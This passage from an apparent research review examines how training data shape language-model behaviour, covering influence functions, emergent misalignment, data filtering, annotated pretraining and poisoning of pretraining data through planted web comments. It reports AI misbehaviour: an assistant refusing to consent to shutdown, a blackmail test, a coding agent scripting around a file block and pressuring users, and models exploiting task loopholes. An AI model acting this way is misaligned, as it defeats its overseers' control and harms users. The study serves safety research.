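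The evidence is thin, however, because the results depend so much on wording. When the researchers relabelled the two moves "Circle" and "Square" and disguised the game, the three larger chatbots went from cooperating in every round to cooperating in 36% to 52% of rounds. The researchers don't report the same test for the base model, which may have favoured "Cooperate" as the friendlier and more familiar word, regardless of the payoffs. They also used an older set of prompts for the base model than for their main results.

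Players can't threaten or deceive anyone in the game either, and someone who had just blackmailed a partner into cooperating might still cooperate in it.

### Whether models spring back

Post-training may produce some social habits and suppress others, but these changes may not last. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to return towards what they learned in pretraining, and call this tendency elasticity.

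Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the less space it needs to store it. Pretraining data vastly outnumber fine-tuning data, so the model has far more invested in fitting them. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each dataset should change roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

(change in fit to fine-tuning data) / (change in fit to pretraining data) ≈ (size of pretraining data) / (size of fine-tuning data).

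If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning data, the model should lose its fine-tuned behaviour about a thousand times as fast as its pretrained behaviour.

Researchers trained models to produce one kind of output, such as positive film reviews or safe answers, and then trained them to produce the opposite. Models that had received more of the first round of training lost the behaviour faster at first. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

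Elasticity concerns what happens when somebody trains a chatbot again. The chatbot doesn't move back towards its base model while people talk to it, because conversations don't change its internal numbers. The film-review experiment also trained the models on the opposite behaviour, so the new examples account for some of the loss. The junk-tweet study gives a fairer test, since training on ordinary web pages alone made Llama more willing to help with harmful requests. But that change isn't necessarily a return to the base model's behaviour, and the study didn't compare the two.

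Later training can weaken dispositions a model learned earlier. OpenAI, for example, found that the effects of its midtraining documents faded after further training.

The older behaviour an elastic model returns to may also be better in some ways and worse in others. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that if someone trained the finished SmolLM3 on more web text and it reverted, it would flatter people less but be easier to talk out of a correct answer. Its social sycophancy should fall from 74.5% towards the base model's 41.2%, while its rate of giving way on facts should rise from 42.6% towards 65.9%.

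## Tracing behaviour to training documents

Saved copies of a model can show when a habit appeared, but not which documents it came from. Suppose a model threatens to tell a user's wife what he has been asking about unless he keeps his subscription. A researcher might suspect that the threat came from a forum thread in the training data about a boyfriend who threatened to publish photos. To test this directly, the researcher could retrain the model without that thread and see whether the threat becomes less likely. Nobody can do this for every document in a pretraining collection, so researchers use data attribution to estimate what retraining would show.

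### Influence functions

The standard estimate is the influence function, a technique that statisticians have used since the 1970s. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, written together as θ, to make the total loss over all N documents as small as possible. Now give one document z a little extra weight, ε. Training would then minimise

ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓ_N(θ) + ε ℓ_z(θ).

At the lowest point, the slope of this sum is zero:

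Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ) + ε ∇ℓ_z(θ) = 0.

If ε changes, θ has to shift to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ_z(θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θ).

Let f(θ) measure the behaviour, for example as the log of the probability that the model gives to the threat. By the chain rule, the influence of z on the behaviour is

df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_z(θ).

The formula has three parts:

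- **The gradient of the document's loss, ∇ℓ_z.** This shows how the model's error on the document would change if each internal number moved slightly. Training on the document pushes the numbers the opposite way.
- **The inverse curvature, H⁻¹.** H measures how sharply the slope of the total loss changes as the numbers move. Where the rest of the data hold a number firmly in place, the curvature is high and one document can move it only a little.
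- **The gradient of the behaviour, ∇f.** This shows which movements of the numbers make the behaviour more likely.

Removing the document reduces its weight from 1 to 0, so ε is −1 and the predicted effect is the influence with its sign reversed.

A very small case shows how this works. Suppose the whole model is one number, m, which estimates an average. The training data are nine zeros and a one, and the loss on a data point x is ½(x − m)². Training gives m = 0.1. The gradient of the loss on the one is m − 1, or −0.9. Each data point adds 1 to the curvature, so H = 10. The behaviour is m itself, so its gradient is 1. The influence of the one is therefore

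−1 × (1/10) × (−0.9) = 0.09,

and removing it should shift the estimate by −0.09. Retraining on the nine zeros gives an estimate of 0, which is a shift of −0.10. The prediction is slightly off because the formula keeps the curvature at 10 when only nine data points remain.

The errors can be larger for groups. Each zero has an influence of −0.01, so removing five should raise the estimate by 0.05. But the remaining four zeros and a one average 0.2, so the true rise is 0.10, twice the prediction. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that, in language models too, adding up the scores of single documents doesn't give the effect of the whole group. This problem arises with forums, because one thread among millions will hardly ever matter by itself.

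### The shutdown reply

A model with a billion parameters has a curvature matrix with a billion rows and a billion columns, which is far too big to store, let alone invert. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) approximates the matrix with a method called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from much smaller matrices. This made it possible to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest previously studied this way had 300 million.

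Scoring the documents also takes a lot of computation, because each one needs its own gradient. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a billion tokens with a model of about a billion parameters takes 145 hours on one H100 chip. At that rate, scoring Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens would take almost a century. The team's shortcuts, which include using a smaller model as a stand-in, reduce the time to 7.5 hours per billion tokens, or about five years for all of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens.

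Grosse and colleagues traced a reply from an AI assistant after a user told it that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages had little to do with the subject. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, and another was about a struggling Israeli government. They shared only short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing".

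For the model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared few words with the reply but had a related theme. In the most influential one, a spaceship's computer called Hal seems lonely and asks why its crew has to leave. In another, a man dying of thirst in the desert comes face to face with a snake. A third is a comic and miserable argument between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses. (The researchers found that one in a separate search, limited to documents that shared distinctive words with the query.)

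Only the passage about Hal concerns a machine. If the estimates are right, a model's plea to stay switched on draws on people's writing about survival as well as on science fiction. Anthropic mentioned only science fiction when it later explained the blackmail test, but that test involved a threat rather than a plea, and the two may have different sources. The researchers also searched only part of the pretraining data. They applied the formula to the pretrained model, although a fine-tuned one had written the reply, so they couldn't see what post-training contributed.

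"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found that influence was usually spread over many documents instead of a handful. The paper also reports that influence functions are poor predictors of what happens when a neural network is actually retrained. The formula estimates how a finished model would change if a document counted slightly more in training, so a document that changed how the model developed early in training could have had a much larger effect than its score suggests.

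### Bad advice with unequal effects

The effect of retraining is easier to check when the suspect data are a small set used for fine-tuning, as in cases of emergent misalignment. In these cases, a chatbot fine-tuned on insecure code, or on wrong advice about one subject, can start giving harmful answers about many other subjects.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice. They did the same with advice about cars and education. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and another model rated the answers. Some of the questions are similar to those people ask on advice forums. In one, a man whose girlfriend left him six months ago and blocked his number asks how he can make her talk to him. More than 95% of the model's answers were acceptable before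 the training, but about 45% were misaligned after it was trained on the career advice.

To calculate influence, the team used the model's own answers as the behaviour, and weighted each by how much better or worse it was than the average answer to the same question. This cancels out whatever good and bad answers have in common, such as being in English. The researchers then removed a fifth of the career advice and retrained the model, repeating each version 12 times with different random starts and orders:

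| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Chosen at random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to a safety classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful, according to the classifier | about 47% |

The influence scores therefore helped predict the effects of retraining, and they did so across their whole range. When the team trained models on one tenth of the examples at a time, the most influential tenth produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the least influential tenth about 20 points less. But even the least influential examples made a model misaligned. The misalignment did not come from a small set of examples, and removing the most influential fifth left most of it in place.

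Paulo and colleagues then tried to find out what made some examples more influential. They had a model rate each one for how wrong it was, how much harm it could do, how vulnerable the user was, how subtle the error was and how confident the advice sounded. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlation was only moderate, and choosing examples by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation. Part of the answer may be that some examples teach the bad advice itself more strongly.

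An example's influence also depends on the model. The rankings from two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on the car advice and sometimes negative on the other two subjects. Filtering Olmo's data also worked less well when the team used another model's scores. So even an accurate trace in one chatbot wouldn't show which documents matter in another.

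### Tracing a trait

A training document can get a high influence score for a single reply because it shares irrelevant details with that reply. In one example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a misaligned chatbot answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy rules. Ordinary influence functions gave high scores to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and, oddly, food.

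Their alternative is to trace a trait. They take a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to evil, much like the persona vectors described earlier, and use the model's activation along it as the behaviour:

f(θ) = v · a(x; θ),

where a(x; θ) is the activation at one layer when the model processes the text x. The rest of the formula stays the same. For the revenge answer, this version pointed to examples about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

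Researchers tested Concept Influence on four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code and faulty arithmetic, respectively. The researchers removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how evil its answers were. Concept Influence separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions in every set.

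Both methods took about 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples. A much simpler method, which Yang and colleagues used to score datasets for sycophancy, took 57 seconds. It measures only how strongly each example activates the direction. It often worked about as well, but it sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic examples, where the wrong answers don't look evil.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on real conversations that volunteers had written to train assistants, 2 to 3% of which were toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The simple method did best. Training on only the 5% of conversations it rated safest still gave an instruction-following score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small on a 100-point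 scale, and unlike forum threads, these conversations were examples for an assistant to imitate.

### When the methods disagree

Researchers can use many methods to attribute a behaviour to forums, and the choice matters. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 of them on seven models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, as influence functions do. Others compared the model's internal states, used a separate model to compare meanings, or counted shared words.

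Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on comparisons of meaning. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Chance accuracy was 50%, and accuracy was reliably above 75% only between methods of the same kind. The pattern was similar across models. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

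Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested several gradient methods on a habit with a known cause, since disagreement between methods doesn't show which is right. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from ten examples and then through reinforcement learning that gave some replies a bonus for containing it. In an earlier version of the experiment, Nautiyal had removed the replies that earned the bonus and retrained the model, which made the habit 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common in three runs. Removing the same number of other replies changed nothing, so the rewarded replies were a cause of the habit.

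The attribution methods picked out the right training steps more than four times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, with no information about "QZXBT", did slightly better in two of the three runs. The methods had mostly detected when the model was learning something, regardless of what it was. When Nautiyal looked for individual replies and corrected for how fluent they were, the results changed from run to run, and even when the same saved model generated a new batch of replies.

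The gradient of the word "QZXBT" by itself did match the habit in all three runs, but the gradient of the whole reply did not reliably match it. A threat is also often a short part of a long post, so scoring each sentence or word separately may work better than scoring whole documents. This is still a guess, because Nautiyal's test used a nonsense word, which is much easier to isolate than a threat.

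### Resemblance, influence and cause

A training document resembles a behaviour if the two share words, subject matter or internal activations. It has influence if a formula predicts that giving it more weight in training would make the behaviour more likely. It is a cause if the behaviour changes when the model is trained without the document.

The study closest to the seeding claim, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), investigated what sort of web page lies behind the misaligned characters that bad fine-tuning brings out. The team used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features, each active on only a few kinds of text, to find features that grew stronger when four chatbots were trained on bad advice. Strengthening one of these features in an otherwise well-behaved Gemma model made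 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. In a Qwen model, strengthening a feature the team labelled "Machiavellian Strategist" made 16% of answers misaligned.

The researchers then searched a million web pages from Olmo 3's data mix for those that activated the features most. They found fan pages about villains, angry or sarcastic blog posts, stories of domination, and first-person accounts of abuse. These results show only resemblance, which is not enough to establish the seeding claim. A woman's account of how her husband controlled her can activate the same feature as a villain's boast about controlling people. A developer who deleted every high-scoring page would also delete her account, including whatever she wrote about why the control was wrong.

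Vetter and colleagues then trained chatbots on 1,000 of the pages they had found. They had a model write a question that each page could answer, and cleaned up the formatting without changing the content. Training the same Gemma model on these pages made at most 4.6% of its answers misaligned and about a third incoherent. They then had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these produced 10.4% misaligned answers and far less incoherence. Training on questions and answers inspired by random pages produced 4.0% misaligned answers.

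The subject matter had some effect, but only after a model had rewritten the pages as an assistant's replies. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on these replies may attach a character the model already knows to the role of assistant. The original pages could still have an effect in pretraining, where a page doesn't have to work as an answer. The pages also came from a substitute collection, because the developers of the four chatbots haven't published their training data. The team describes its attribution as correlational. It could not afford the direct test, which would add or remove such pages during pretraining.

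Training data can also cause a behaviour that no document in it resembles. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 drops a correct answer when a user objects, and found that the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. A similar test by Yang and colleagues showed a much smaller rise. In about half of the preference data, a large Qwen model wrote every preferred answer and a very small one wrote every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give way to a user.

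Olmo gave in to mistaken users 35% of the time when Blank and colleagues trained it on only those preference pairs, and 0.6% of the time when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The pairs were clearly responsible, yet the team found no conversation in the data in which the assistant gives in this way. Removing up to 60,000 of the examples that an attribution method ranked as most responsible had little effect. The habit seems to have come from slight differences in style across the whole dataset.

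This effect may depend on training with pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the team trained Olmo to imitate the preferred answers alone, its tendency to give way increased by less than half as much as it did with pairs. Pretraining has no rejected answers, so conversational text may not pass on habits in the same way. Still, the result means that failing to find threats like the model's own in the training data doesn't rule out the data as the cause.

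### From a threat to forum posts

A convincing trace would have to start from behaviour that a model repeats, because a single alarming reply could be a fluke and its details could mislead the search, as they did with the revenge answer. Researchers would need a model that makes threats at a measurable rate across many situations without being asked to. They would also need all of its training data, including the examples used in post-training. In the case of Claude's blackmail, only Anthropic has that data.

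Researchers could then use attribution to list the training documents that may have caused the behaviour. If forum posts ranked high with several kinds of method and in repeated training runs, and the ranking did better than simple controls such as the size of the gradient, the result would be worth taking seriously. But it would only be a reason to run the decisive experiment, which is to remove those posts as a group and pretrain the model again from the start.

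The retrained model should have the same training data as the original except for that text, as in the forum experiment proposed earlier. Other models should be trained with an equal amount of different text removed, either chosen at random or taken from other writing about coercion, such as crime novels. If only the model trained without the forum posts made fewer threats, and it could still recognise a threat and converse as well as the others, the posts would be a cause of the original model's threats.

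Nobody has published a study that traces how a language model treats people to specific training documents. The closest work, by Coalson and colleagues, is on toxic language. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, scored every document for its influence on toxic output, and retrained the model from scratch without the highest-scoring documents. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

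The scores had failed partly because toxic and harmless documents share so many common words. The team therefore subtracted each document's influence on harmless text and scored every token separately. It selected 2% of the tokens and trained new models to avoid predicting them. These models were up to ten times less toxic and about as fluent as before. The method is useful for reducing toxicity, but it gives weaker evidence about where the toxicity came from, because training a model not to predict an insult teaches it something that leaving the insult out would not. Matlin and colleagues stress that removing text, changing its weight and replacing it are different experiments, and that the result of one can't be assumed to hold for the others.

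Some researchers are cautious about unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose an ability instead of repeating pretraining. Unlearning takes much less computation, but the ability can return when the model later trains on unrelated facts, and the model may lose some related knowledge. An unlearning test could help researchers decide which forums to investigate first, but it couldn't show whether those forums caused a model's habit.

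Even full retraining could give a misleading answer if the model has several sources for the same tactic. Suppose the model could learn blackmail from either relationship forums or crime novels alone. Its threats would then become rarer only if both were removed from the training data. So if a model trained without the forum posts made just as many threats, the original model might still have learned to make them from those posts. The posts would not have been necessary, though, and deleting them alone would not have reduced the blackmail.

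## The debate over choosing dispositions through pretraining data

Developers already choose which conversations go into pretraining, if only through rules about votes, length and toxic language. Researchers disagree about whether developers should also use these choices to shape a model's character. Suppose a woman writes on a forum that her boyfriend has threatened to send her photos to her boss, and several commenters tell her to find something she can use against him. A developer could remove the thread, outweigh it with better examples, annotate it, or leave it unchanged and rely on post-training to teach the model to give good advice.

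### Removing bad social text

The main attraction of removing text is that a model can't fall back on something it never learned. *Alignment Pretraining* cites research in which strict filtering left models deeply ignorant of particular technical subjects. The paper suggests that filtering may still be worthwhile for a few kinds of text, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model tell when it is being watched.

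Coercion is harder to filter out of a model than a technical subject, because a capable model could work out how to threaten someone without having read examples. Deleting threads about coercion would also delete victims' accounts of it. For example, a user might write that her boyfriend keeps her bank card so that they don't overspend, wants a photo of wherever she is, and jokes about showing her pictures to her boss. She never mentions abuse, and asks only how to make him less stressed. A model that has read no accounts by people in her position might miss the pattern and suggest a relaxing weekend. The filtering experiments give some reason to worry about this, since strict filters made models worse at recognising toxic text, but none of the experiments tested accounts of abuse.

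*Alignment Pretraining* raises a similar worry about filtering out text about AI. The filtering reduced its models' bad choices, but the researchers don't expect to recommend it, because models would understand AI much less well and so be worse at helping with safety research or advising policymakers.

Someone who favours filtering could reply that developers can keep the woman's account and the comments that condemn the threat, remove only the advice to threaten him back, and add helplines' guides to abusive relationships. This is a reasonable compromise, but it needs a filter that can tell a report of coercion from a recommendation of it, which a search for hostile words can't do. A forum post also shows how warning signs look to someone who hasn't recognised them yet, while a guide lists them in general terms.

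### Whose speech filters remove

Filters make more mistakes on text from some groups of people than from others. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 public pretraining collections. In one, it appeared in only 0.007% of documents. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American Language, particularly when the text came from social media or song lyrics.

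C4 exists both with and without filtering by a list of banned words, so the effect of the list is easy to see. Counts from Deas and colleagues imply that the list removed about 8% of all documents, but 37% of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language. The 37% figure is rough because the classifier was often wrong. Native speakers who checked a sample found identifiable features of the language in fewer than half of the texts.

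Such a filter could remove clear descriptions of abuse. In African American Language, "he be going through my phone" means that he does it regularly. A model that has seen few sentences like this may not recognize that a user who writes one is describing repeated surveillance.

Filters can also remove text because of the people it mentions. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four filters on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual words used for C4 flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of those that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. Not every filter followed this pattern. For example, a list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of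 cisgender people.

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't an error rate for filters in general. The students most often wanted to keep a sentence because it contained practical information. The toxicity classifier released with Dolma had flagged one such sentence, about how to examine a wart. The students also marked 16 sentences as valuable first-person testimony.

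### Adding good examples

Developers can leave the bad threads in and add text that shows better behaviour. Anthropic tested this by training some models on 41 million tokens of documents about the principles they were meant to follow and then on examples of good behaviour, and training others on the examples alone. With anywhere from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, the models also trained on the documents did better in tests where a model acts as an agent.

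The method takes fairly little training and reduces general ability only modestly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2% of the time after post-training. A model trained on such documents only in about the last 1% of its base-model training did almost as well, at 15.2%. Adding the documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points.

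*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* shows how easily later training can undo the benefit. The researchers invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter, under which work goes to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, or hire the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules pick the same crew.

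When the two rules later disagreed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples with ones in which the dispatcher violates the charter by hiring the cheapest crew, and repeated the fine-tuning. This time the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles wouldn't have noticed the change.

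The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. The model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained on unrelated text instead. Despite this improvement, a developer couldn't rely on a safety rule that the model follows only about half the time.

The same study found that the documents do help when the later examples agree with them, so good documents seem more useful as support for post-training than as a substitute for it. The researchers expect leading AI companies to have better methods than theirs.

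Developers also have to decide which examples are good. The models that Kumar and colleagues trained on reports of well-meaning users kept sending money to players who had repeatedly exploited them. Similarly, a model trained on threads in which couples calmly talk things through might advise the user whose boyfriend keeps her bank card that they should communicate better. The training data would also need threads in which the right advice is to save the messages and get help.

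### Keeping the text and annotating it

Annotation keeps the bad thread in the training data and adds commentary in a better voice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reported a test of this approach in August 2026. The researchers started with about 500 million documents (500 billion tokens) from the data mix used to train Olmo 3. A classifier rated each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). The researchers selected every document rated 3 or higher, which made up 5.5% of the tokens, and a random set of less harmful documents with the same total length. Together, these were 51.4 million documents, or about 10% of the collection.

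A Qwen model then wrote a short reflection on each selected document, guided by a constitution setting out the values the assistant should have. The model read the document only up to a random point, and the researchers inserted the reflection there. The reflections are in the first person, relate what has just happened to the constitution and may cite its articles. They average 53 tokens and together added only about 0.5% to the training text. Each reflection follows a special marker, which later also introduces the assistant's replies in a chat.

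Here is an invented example of a reflection in the thread about the photos: "He is using her fear to control her. I would want her to save his messages and tell someone she trusts." The rest of the thread follows, including the comments that recommend blackmail.

On the persona account, the marker lets the model learn about the crowd without copying it. In the earlier example of two imaginary collections, 90% of the replies in one of them applauded a threat. If that collection had reflections that always condemned threats, the model would learn roughly

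p(applause | threat, commenter) = 0.9 and p(applause | threat, assistant) = 0.

Deleting the threads would remove both lessons, and the model would know less about how people on such forums behave.

The researchers trained five models with 3 billion parameters and gave them all the same fine-tuning:

| Model | Harmful documents | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Kept | None |
| Filtered | Excluded from what the model learned to predict | None |
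| Early | Kept | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Kept | Only in the final stage of pretraining |
| Early and late | Kept | Throughout, then again in the final stage |

The early and late models learned to predict exactly the same text, so the comparison between them isolates the effect of timing.

The two models that had reflections from the start were best at choosing answers that fit the constitution. They also made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated, and it can either report this or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. The same two models ranked truthfulness and justice as their highest values, while the other three ranked learning and creativity highest.

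The filtered model is the most relevant to the debate over removal because its training data excluded the harmful documents that were annotated with reflections for three other models. Its values stayed close to the plain model's, and the three models with reflections were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful help. The comparison is imperfect because those three models also had reflections on less harmful documents. In smaller models, reflections on only one of the two kinds of document worked less well than reflections on both.

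Starting early made more difference in the larger experiment on some measures. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the early model made risky choices about 4 percentage points less often than the late one. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the gap was 19 points. The early model's lead on the harder questions about the constitution also grew, from about 7 points to 14. Its lead on the full set of constitution questions hardly changed, and the late model resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the early one.

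Two sizes of model, each trained once, aren't enough to establish a trend. The small models all did about equally well on the dilemmas, so they may have been too weak for the test to reveal differences between them. The result also fits poorly with *Alignment Pretraining*, where adding documents late in training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. But that study's documents described AIs making choices much like those in its tests, and adding documents late may be enough for familiar situations but not for new ones.

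The gain on the dilemmas also appeared only when the fine-tuning examples showed the assistant reflecting in the same first-person style. When the researchers used the same prompts with ordinary answers, the early model lost its advantage. Using the same marker in pretraining and fine-tuning made little difference. Some values did carry over directly from pretraining, though. When the researchers removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the early model still cited that article at 21% of the usual rate on average, while the plain model never cited it.

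This dependence is a serious weakness, because a company that fine-tunes an open model on its own data may lose much of the benefit. When the team trained the five finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the values of all five weakened, though the early models kept their lead. Simple jailbreaks succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, up from about 2%. The researchers reply that adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry training restored most of what the models had lost. They haven't yet tested whether the values survive reinforcement learning. They also measured values by comparing the probabilities of written options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

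Annotating advice forums would also be difficult because a reflection written halfway through a post would be based on only half of one person's story. If the reflections usually sided with the narrator, they would teach the assistant to accept the first account it is given, which is a form of social sycophancy. The model that writes the reflections would have to learn to point out that the other person's account might differ, except when this would help an abuser.

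### Leaving dispositions to post-training

Post-training is easier to target and correct than pretraining. A developer who finds that a chatbot gives cruel advice can change the examples or rewards without repeating pretraining, the longest stage of training. Post-training can also have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The trained models improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training hadn't covered, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them.

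The AI Futures Project argues that pretraining is only "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be rather than like the robots in science fiction. Claude also seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, though most people who write on the internet don't. The group attributes unintended habits such as sycophancy more to post-training rewards than to pretraining text.

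The group's main experimental evidence comes from an Anthropic study that trained Claude on fake documents. When the documents said that Claude often cheats on its tasks by exploiting loopholes, the model cheated more, but even simple post-training aimed at this behaviour removed most of the effect. The group also expects post-training to use a growing share of computing power and therefore to matter more, though it admits it knows of no formal argument linking the two.

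The group expects training on difficult tasks to make models put success above everything else. It cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that had been told not to edit a file. When the company blocked its access, the agent tried to get around the block with a script, then tried to persuade users to edit the file. If rewards for finishing tasks can produce this kind of manipulation, cleaning up the forum data wouldn't prevent it.

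Two findings support the group's conclusion. OpenAI found that the effects of documents about good and bad AIs mostly faded after reasoning training. In the dispatcher experiment, 164 examples had more effect than 190 million tokens of documents. That result also undermines the argument from computing power, since training on the examples used almost no computing power.

The group's claim about sycophancy is only partly right. The flattery that Yang and colleagues measured rose mainly with training on example answers, a part of post-training that doesn't involve rewards. Pretraining also somewhat affected the yielding that Huang and Cai studied. The verdicts that some copies of the model from pretraining gave without any pressure already predicted 30 to 45% of the variation in which stories the released model would yield on, so "minority influence" is a fair description of pretraining's role.

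*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* provides stronger evidence on the other side. Its early and plain models had identical post-training, yet the early model made risky choices about 18 percentage points less often. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* also differed after identical post-training. But unlike OpenAI's experiment, neither study included the long reinforcement learning that leading models now go through.

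A reader of the AI Futures Project's post raised a different objection, that a model may fall back on characters it learned in pretraining when it meets situations that post-training didn't cover. Chatbots that encourage people's delusions reminded the reader of Iago, the flattering schemer in Shakespeare's *Othello*. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail test also relies on a gap in post-training. Even a small gap could matter. If post-training settled a chatbot's behaviour in 99% of 10 million daily conversations, it would leave the behaviour unsettled in 100,000 conversations a day.

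Post-training can also damage good dispositions by accident. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama model that had learned compassion for animals in midtraining and trained copies either to be helpful or to write code. The coding version scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpful one on English questions about animals, and 26 points higher on questions in other languages. So a developer who plans to leave dispositions to post-training has to check how both its safety data and its ordinary helpfulness data affect them.

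### Who chooses the norms

All four policies require somebody to decide how people ought to treat each other. Whoever builds a filter has to define bad advice, and whoever writes a constitution has to decide when loyalty to a partner matters more than honesty. *Alignment Pretraining* leaves open which values AI systems should have, and notes that people with bad intentions could use the same techniques to instil their own values.

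Leaving the matter to post-training doesn't avoid the question. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups mostly disagree, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained base models on mixtures in which a share p of the answers came from the first group and the rest from the second. They then measured

A(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

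where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model sided with each group. If A were equal to p, the model would reflect the mixture. On questions that the training had covered, all five training recipes instead exaggerated the majority. A model trained on answers that were 70% Democratic would side with Democrats more than 70% of the time. The exaggeration mostly went away when the models reasoned before answering.

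Some training recipes also made a preference hard to reverse. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced mixture made the model balanced again, but preference training on the same mixture barely changed it. Preference training restored balance in a strongly one-sided model only when a clear majority of the answers in the data came from the other side.

Similarly, if seven in ten forum commenters think a partner's jealousy is a reason to leave, a chatbot fine-tuned on their verdicts might say so nearly every time, and the view of the other three would almost disappear.

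Developers may also push models towards different norms without meaning to. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in cases where personal preferences conflict with cultural norms. Tuning moved Llama the furthest towards allowing personal preferences, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following cultural norms. A woman whose parents object to her moving in with her boyfriend might therefore get different advice depending on which company's model she asks.

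Yang and colleagues conclude from their work on flattery that if models learn to flatter mostly from example answers, the developers who chose those answers are more responsible for the habit than the users who later rated flattering replies highly.

### Planted text and disclosure

Outsiders can also try to choose a model's dispositions by writing text for it to learn from. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated in July how often a comment planted on an ordinary web page would end up in pretraining data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text of the page, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters used for Olmo 3's data. The overall chance is

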